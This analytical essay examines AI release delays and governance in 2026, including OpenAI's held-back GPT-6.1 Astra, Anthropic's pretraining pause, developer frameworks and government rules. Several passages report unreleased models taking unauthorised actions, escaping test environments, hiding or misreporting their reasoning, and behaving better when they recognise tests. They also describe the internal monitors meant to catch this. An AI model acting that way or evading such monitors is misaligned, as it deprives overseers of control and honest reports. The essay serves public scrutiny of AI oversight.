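In OpenAI's favour, it had reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a sibling model called GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes specific tests for such behaviour, including whether the model respects warnings and whether it leaves a planted temptation alone during difficult hacking problems. OpenAI could have used tests like these to explain what GPT-6.1 Astra had got wrong.

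### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's chief executive described the company's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One was a six-week pause in pretraining, the first stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's paragraph on this pause. Press accounts conflated some of the measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a six-week delay to a public release, but the passages it quotes from the essay give no release dates.

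| Measure | Reason given in the essay | How long |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard Anthropic wants for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Later pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

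Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the first measure, the release pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, leads with the third, the training delay. Both are accurate, but they give different impressions of what Anthropic did. The release pause mainly addresses misuse by customers. It applies to new models, so it didn't remove anyone's access to Fable 5.2. The training delay addresses theft and the model's own behaviour, and customers will notice it only if a future model arrives late.

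Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay had begun before the essay came out, since an Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned pretraining delays in Mills's article six days earlier.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. This may delay Anthropic's model development more than the six weeks will, because those people will not be building models when training resumes.

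### The models staff keep using

A company may still use a model internally while withholding it from the public. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

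Restricting a model to internal use is a reasonable way to reduce misuse, because employees are much less likely than strangers to plan a cyberattack, but it does little to stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. A customer's agent can usually reach that customer's files, whereas an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the next model. Mills notes that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents.

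Anthropic accepted the objection. Its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The limit on one model's internal use fits that reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which doesn't answer the objection. However, OpenAI's published sequence of protections includes monitoring of internal use.

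Both companies had described some of this monitoring by September. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

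The best argument for starting with internal use is that a company can watch its own staff's agents more closely than millions of customers' agents, and can stop them all at once. But a fast agent can do a lot in half an hour, and monitoring works only if the monitor can tell what the model is doing. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. One researcher told her that if models became smarter than people, they would be able to trick people, and many existing safety schemes would stop working.

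Keeping the best models inside the companies that built them would also concentrate power, as Solaiman warned in 2023. These models are already producing important results. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If companies never release such models, outsiders will depend on those companies to choose which problems the models work on.

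### Can outsiders check?

Jain said OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for safety, and Amodei wrote of a higher standard for alignment and security. Neither gave a number that outsiders could use to check whether a model had passed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's training delay might be "safety-washing", since the company could have just finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose such a deception because Amodei had made the claim so publicly.

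That offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a generous description of a pause that suited the schedule. The outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who work inside Anthropic with employee-like access could in principle tell the difference. For everyone else, the most useful disclosure would be the test result that caused each delay and the result that ended it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra provides part of the latter, which is why outsiders can criticise that release in any detail.

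### Rivals and shareholders

The usual argument against a developer pausing alone is that others will carry on. Anthropic has made this argument in its policy document, which PC Gamer quoted when reporting that the company had dropped an earlier promise to pause dangerous development. The document warns that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

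A six-week delay is only a limited test of this worry. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. Anthropic could probably absorb one such delay, but not one before every model. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, so at least one rival was launching a stronger model while Anthropic waited.

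RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended this position as rational, arguing that if Anthropic thinks a good outcome is more likely when it stays among the leaders, it should ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and each rival may believe the same about itself.

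Another suspicion is that the companies benefit from appearing cautious. Anthropic's shares had started trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay. The company also had a reputation to repair, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that it was not a safe AI lab. OpenAI's timing was convenient too, since it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

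One morning's share price weakens the claim that the delay must be sincere because it is expensive, at least for investors, but other news may have moved the price, and it can't show why Anthropic acted. The permanent transfer of staff is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic will still be giving something up after the publicity has passed. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a model that would have appealed to customers, although it had a replacement on sale seven weeks later.

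### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei answers the worry about rivals by arguing that a leading company can pull them towards better practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He concedes that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

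Mowshowitz (2026) attacks that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and he considers even its "top" safety standard "woefully inadequate". A company that raises everyone's standards a little while making everyone faster may leave the world worse off. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise others' standards. He likes the recruiting story but doubts it slightly, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a safety practice whether or not it influenced them.

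The events of the autumn don't settle the argument. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months before Anthropic announced its own delays, so Anthropic's delays can't have prompted OpenAI's decision. Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier in September may have had some influence, but both companies were also dealing with models that exceeded their instructions. The disagreement depends partly on how much influence a company loses by being second, which nobody has measured. If it loses only a little, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because the extra influence from being first would not justify the extra speed.

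### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants legislation that would slow every American developer at once. His essay proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. According to Nolan, the risk assessments would cover internal training runs.

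Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which can then do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for this ability. Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation and can't start the next until a waiting period ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because people could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's trial will therefore do little to slow the company down, but it is useful for learning how to run such a rule.

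Johnson reports that Amodei is open to two ways of controlling the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could block them from training and deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary. It would need to define the standard, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far not disclosed.

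Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He argues that a company that complies should still be open to lawsuits if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that lawsuits alone are not enough because the incentives they create don't match the risks.

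## The decision criteria compared

In most of the nine cases, nobody said in advance what would have to happen before a restriction ended.

| Case | Harm feared | Evidence at the time | Form of restriction | Who decided | Condition for moving on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Cheap propaganda and spam | Sample texts, no known misuse | Four sizes over nine months | OpenAI | None fixed | Full release, little misuse of GPT-2 itself |
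| Galactica, 2022 | Convincing scientific falsehoods | Users' examples, Meta's own scores | Demo closed, weights left up | Meta | None published | Demo never reopened |
| ChatGPT, from 2022 | False answers; for critics, cheating | Known faults of earlier models | None by OpenAI, blocks by schools | OpenAI, then schools | None for the release | Blocks lifted, cheating continued |
| LLaMA and gpt-oss, 2023–2025 | Misuse nobody can monitor | Little for LLaMA, attack tests for gpt-oss | Approved researchers only; a three-week delay | Meta; OpenAI | None for LLaMA; below "High" for gpt-oss | LLaMA leaked, gpt-oss released |
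| Deep research, 2025 | Possibly mass persuasion | Three tests, none of changed minds | No API for several months | OpenAI | None stated | API opened |
| GPT-4o, 2025–2026 | Flattery, harm to fragile users | A weekend of public use, later lawsuits | Rollback, then retirement | OpenAI | None stated | Update undone, protests at the retirement |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Automated hacking | Real flaws, independent tests | Selected defenders only | Anthropic | Better safeguards, no stated standard | Safeguarded model public after 63 days |
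| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking, foreign access | One reported bypass; "Mythos-like" ability | Shutdown; preview for about 20 companies | US government, by order and by request | None published | Fable 5 controls lifted after 18 days, GPT-5.6 public after 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Unauthorised actions, misuse | Internal tests, scores unpublished | Models held back, training delayed | OpenAI; Anthropic | Undisclosed internal standards | GPT-6.2 Astra released, Anthropic's pause continues |

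Developers have generally not said in advance what would end a delay. The clearest exception is gpt-oss, whose test results OpenAI compared with a threshold it had written months earlier. Without a stated threshold, a delay ends when the developer decides it has lasted long enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the danger has fallen or commercial pressure has grown. The leading developers do have written rules for their most dangerous models, and governments have recently added some of their own.

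### The developers' own rules

OpenAI has the plainest rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, it doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked ability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, which GPT-6 Astra reached, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

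The rule depends almost entirely on the word "sufficiently", which it does not quantify. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The rule may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, although the company still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra on 1 September.

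Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- It could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
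- People rely on it so much, and it has so much access to sensitive systems, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Anthropic's release policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was the main reason the company restricted Mythos Preview. This explains how the company could make its most prominent release decision outside its own policy.

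For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations require a developer to make "a strong argument" that its model won't lead to catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting them unilaterally, although in earlier versions of the policy it promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other companies did.

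Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy contains "no pre-deployment gate mechanism". This is mostly right. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months, but the reports don't accompany individual releases. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but doesn't name a result that would stop the release. Its closest commitment to a gate is a promise to keep at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse, because releasing a dangerous model without them would break the policy.

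Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after the company writes a case that the safeguards are adequate and one of its own governance bodies accepts that case.

All three developers take some account of what rivals do. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to check first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

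Anthropic's allowance for rivals differs in that the company commits to delay in two situations. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the fourth threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither commitment covers what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

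### Which outside rules can stop a release

The European Union has the strongest outside rule. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. (The AI Act presumes such potential in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.) Developers who sign the code agree to define levels of risk in advance, release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act duties behind the code are legally binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

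California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law doesn't let the state block a release, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which makes the developer's voluntary commitments enforceable.

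This gives companies a reason to keep their legal promises modest. OpenAI put its legal promises in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It said in its May 2026 announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. The state may therefore be unable to enforce either company's more ambitious commitments.

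The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Among other things, companies should make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

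The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form a monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines and release several models before an auditor reported on any of them.

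The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers of open models have not signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has taken a harder tone on incidents. In October its new AI task force told companies to report them and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

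| Rule | Can it stop a release? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Only through the company's own judgement | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, until safeguards are "sufficient" | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, until the safety case is adequate | A governance body inside the company |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | The developer first, then the European Commission |
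| California's SB 53 | No, it requires disclosure | The state can fine, not block |
| White House Accord | No | The companies |

Governments have so far interrupted models by using other powers rather than the written rules for release. Italy used data protection law in 2023 and the United States used export controls in June 2026, neither of which contains a test for whether an AI model is safe enough to release. The US executive order of that month added only a review that gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

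### What a delay is worth

A developer can't use any of these rules to work out how long to wait. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose defenders need three months to get ready for a new model. Once released, the model would bring 6 units of benefit a month, but it would also do 10 units of harm a month until the defenders are ready. The developer can release it now or wait three months and use that time to prepare the defenders.

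| Situation | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 10 a month, no rival | 30 | 18 | +12 |
| Harm of 10 a month, rival releases an equal model after one month | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Harm of 5 a month, no rival | 15 | 18 | −3 |

In the second row, the rival's model is available from the second month onward, with the same harms and benefits, so the first developer's delay affects only the first month. This reduces the value of waiting by two-thirds, but the value remains positive because delaying release during that first month is still worth 10 − 6 = 4. "Others will release it anyway" is therefore an argument for shortening the delay, but not by itself for eliminating it.

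The delay can become a net loss if preparing the defenders also uses resources. Suppose this preparation subtracts 5 units from the delay's value, however long the delay turns out to matter. The delay is still worth 7 units without a rival, but with a rival it results in a net loss of 1 unit.

The assumption most likely to fail is that defenders use the time. If they do nothing during the three-month delay, the same 30 units of harm arrive later and 18 units of benefit are lost. If the probability that they prepare is *p*, the expected value of the delay without a rival is 30*p* − 18, so waiting is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60%. For cheating, *p* seems low, because some schools still hadn't secured their assessments four years after ChatGPT. It was probably much higher for the large companies in Project Glasswing, which could repair their own code.

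A developer can also lose less benefit during a delay by giving the model to selected users. If this keeps 2 of the 6 units of monthly benefit, the delay loses 12 units instead of 18, and its net value rises from 12 to 18. This is the best argument for restricted access over keeping a model in the laboratory, provided that none of the selected users causes harm.

The calculation treats harm as a steady flow, but a model might do almost none for months and then contribute to a disaster. A 1% monthly chance of 1,000 units of harm also averages 10 a month, but few people would regard it as the same risk. The calculation also leaves out what a developer learns from public use, which is the main reason OpenAI gives for releasing early. It offsets one person's harm with another's benefit, as if both fell on the same person. Nobody in the nine cases had figures as good as these, so the choice between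 the first row and the third was usually a guess.

### When the guess is wrong

A mistaken decision to release a model does less harm if the developer can reverse it. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered misuse in biology and hacking "relatively low-stakes" for models on an API, reasoning that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the developer could then withdraw the model. This approach works for harms that start small and are visible to the developer, but less well for a single attack on a power grid or an illness that spreads after the account is closed.

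The argument fails altogether for models with open weights, whose trained refusals are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs.

Toh and Jain propose narrowing access as danger grows, by assigning each system to one of three tiers. They would assess its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and let the most worrying of these decide the tier. Counting independence separately is an improvement, since an agent that can spend money or start other agents can do damage that an equally intelligent chatbot can't. But their top tier, for systems at or near the frontier, is open only to vetted organisations. Applying this rule strictly in December 2026 would take Fable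 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra away from ordinary customers and remove most of the benefit in the calculation above.

For hosted models, this criterion favours acting before anyone depends on the model. Suspending Fable 5 was more disruptive than holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because people already depended on Fable 5, though this does not settle which decision was better justified.

### Baselines and evidence

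Developers have used marginal risk to justify different decisions. OpenAI compared the full GPT-2 with its own previous release, and gpt-oss with other companies' open models. Anthropic compared the results of the Fable 5 bypass with what older and weaker models could do. Each company chose its own baseline, and each comparison supported what the company wanted to do.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's policy commits the company to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the combined risk from everyone's models. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs the explicit agreement of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it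 has done to warn the public. These requirements make the marginal-risk argument more awkward to use, which is probably the right effect, but they don't cap the total risk.

The evidence behind release and withdrawal decisions has improved since 2019, but unevenly. It is strongest for hacking, because testers can build a realistic network, let a model attack it and measure the results in a few days. It is much weaker for harms that depend on how people behave over months, such as losing the habit of writing or becoming attached to a chatbot. The best studies of learning and persuasion came from outside researchers after the products were on sale.

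Unauthorised behaviour lies somewhere between the two. A developer can set up a test with a forbidden shortcut and see whether the model takes it, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in actual use. A developer therefore needs a larger margin before relying on a good result than with hacking, where tests are more likely to underestimate what a model can do than to overestimate it.

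### Who pays

A company that delays a release bears much of the loss itself, in sales and in its lead over competitors. If it releases too early, most of the harm falls on other people, as it did on teachers after ChatGPT's launch. Developers therefore have a reason to release too quickly when the harm is spread thinly over people who aren't their customers. Even developers who sincerely worry about catastrophe have this incentive, since students cheating on essays doesn't damage the company the way a large disaster would.

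Restrictions also harm people who have no part in the decision. The defenders left out of Project Glasswing had no more say than the teachers did. The US officials who caused the shutdown of Fable 5 were little affected by it, which may help explain why they chose such a blunt measure.

Courts can make the developer pay some of the cost. If the families suing over GPT-4o win, OpenAI will have to account for possible damages when it plans future releases of companion-like models. A fine of up to $1 million under SB 53 is too small to have much effect on a company that earns billions, although the publicity from it might.

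### Outside checks

Developers based nearly all of these decisions on their own tests. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that this is a problem even if the tests are good, because deciding that a risk is acceptable takes both technical and moral judgement, and a company's engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone. In older industries, engineers can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but AI has no such standard yet.

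Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can classify their own systems, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies systems against published criteria. This seems the best of the three for routine releases, though officials can overrule such a body, as they seem to have done with the US testing centre over Fable 5.

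Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access, are the newest kind of check. Amodei proposed them in his first essay on slowing AI development, and Anthropic adopted the idea without waiting for others. Its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would work in this way, and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

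Such evaluators could have answered questions that outsiders still can't, including what GPT-6.1 Astra did wrong and whether Anthropic's safeguards became good enough in the first week of June. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine or close the bank, while METR can publish a critical report but can't stop the company from releasing the model the same day.

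Other reviews have similar limits. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to criticise it publicly. They get 30 days, but Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before the board considers the report. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, which by design doesn't assess whether its decisions were good. The auditors under the White House Accord will assess whether a company's controls work, which is useful, but controls can work as intended while the company accepts more risk than the public would.

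### Harms with thresholds and harms without

Whether a developer has to pass any test at all before a release depends on the harm.

| Harm | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Risk tier |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Risk tier |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | No separate tier |
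| Models that escape human control | Threshold for sabotage | No separate threshold | Risk tier |
| Manipulation of people | None | None since April 2025 | Risk tier |
| Cheating, invented references, emotional reliance | None | None | None |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, but included manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it later wrote for regulators. The EU code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, alongside chemical and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind had already added a threshold for it in September 2025. These rules concern models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a dangerous scale, which covers some of what people feared from GPT-2. They don't cover ordinary misinformation, such as a confident false answer about a medicine or a citation of a paper that doesn't exist.

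The table contains no threshold for cheating. One good reason is that a chatbot capable of helping an honest student can also write a dishonest student's essay, and no test of the model can separate the two uses. Another reason is that these rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A product that caused ten million pupils to learn slightly less each year might do more damage than that, but it would fall outside the definition because the harm would not come from a single incident.

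Developers could also set thresholds for slow harms. Before giving a new model to schools, a developer could run a trial like the Turkish mathematics experiment and postpone the launch if exam scores fell by more than a set amount. For a companion-like model, it could set a maximum rate of missed crises in test conversations. OpenAI came closest when it promised, after the GPT-4o update, to let bad behaviour block a launch, but it set no such limit.
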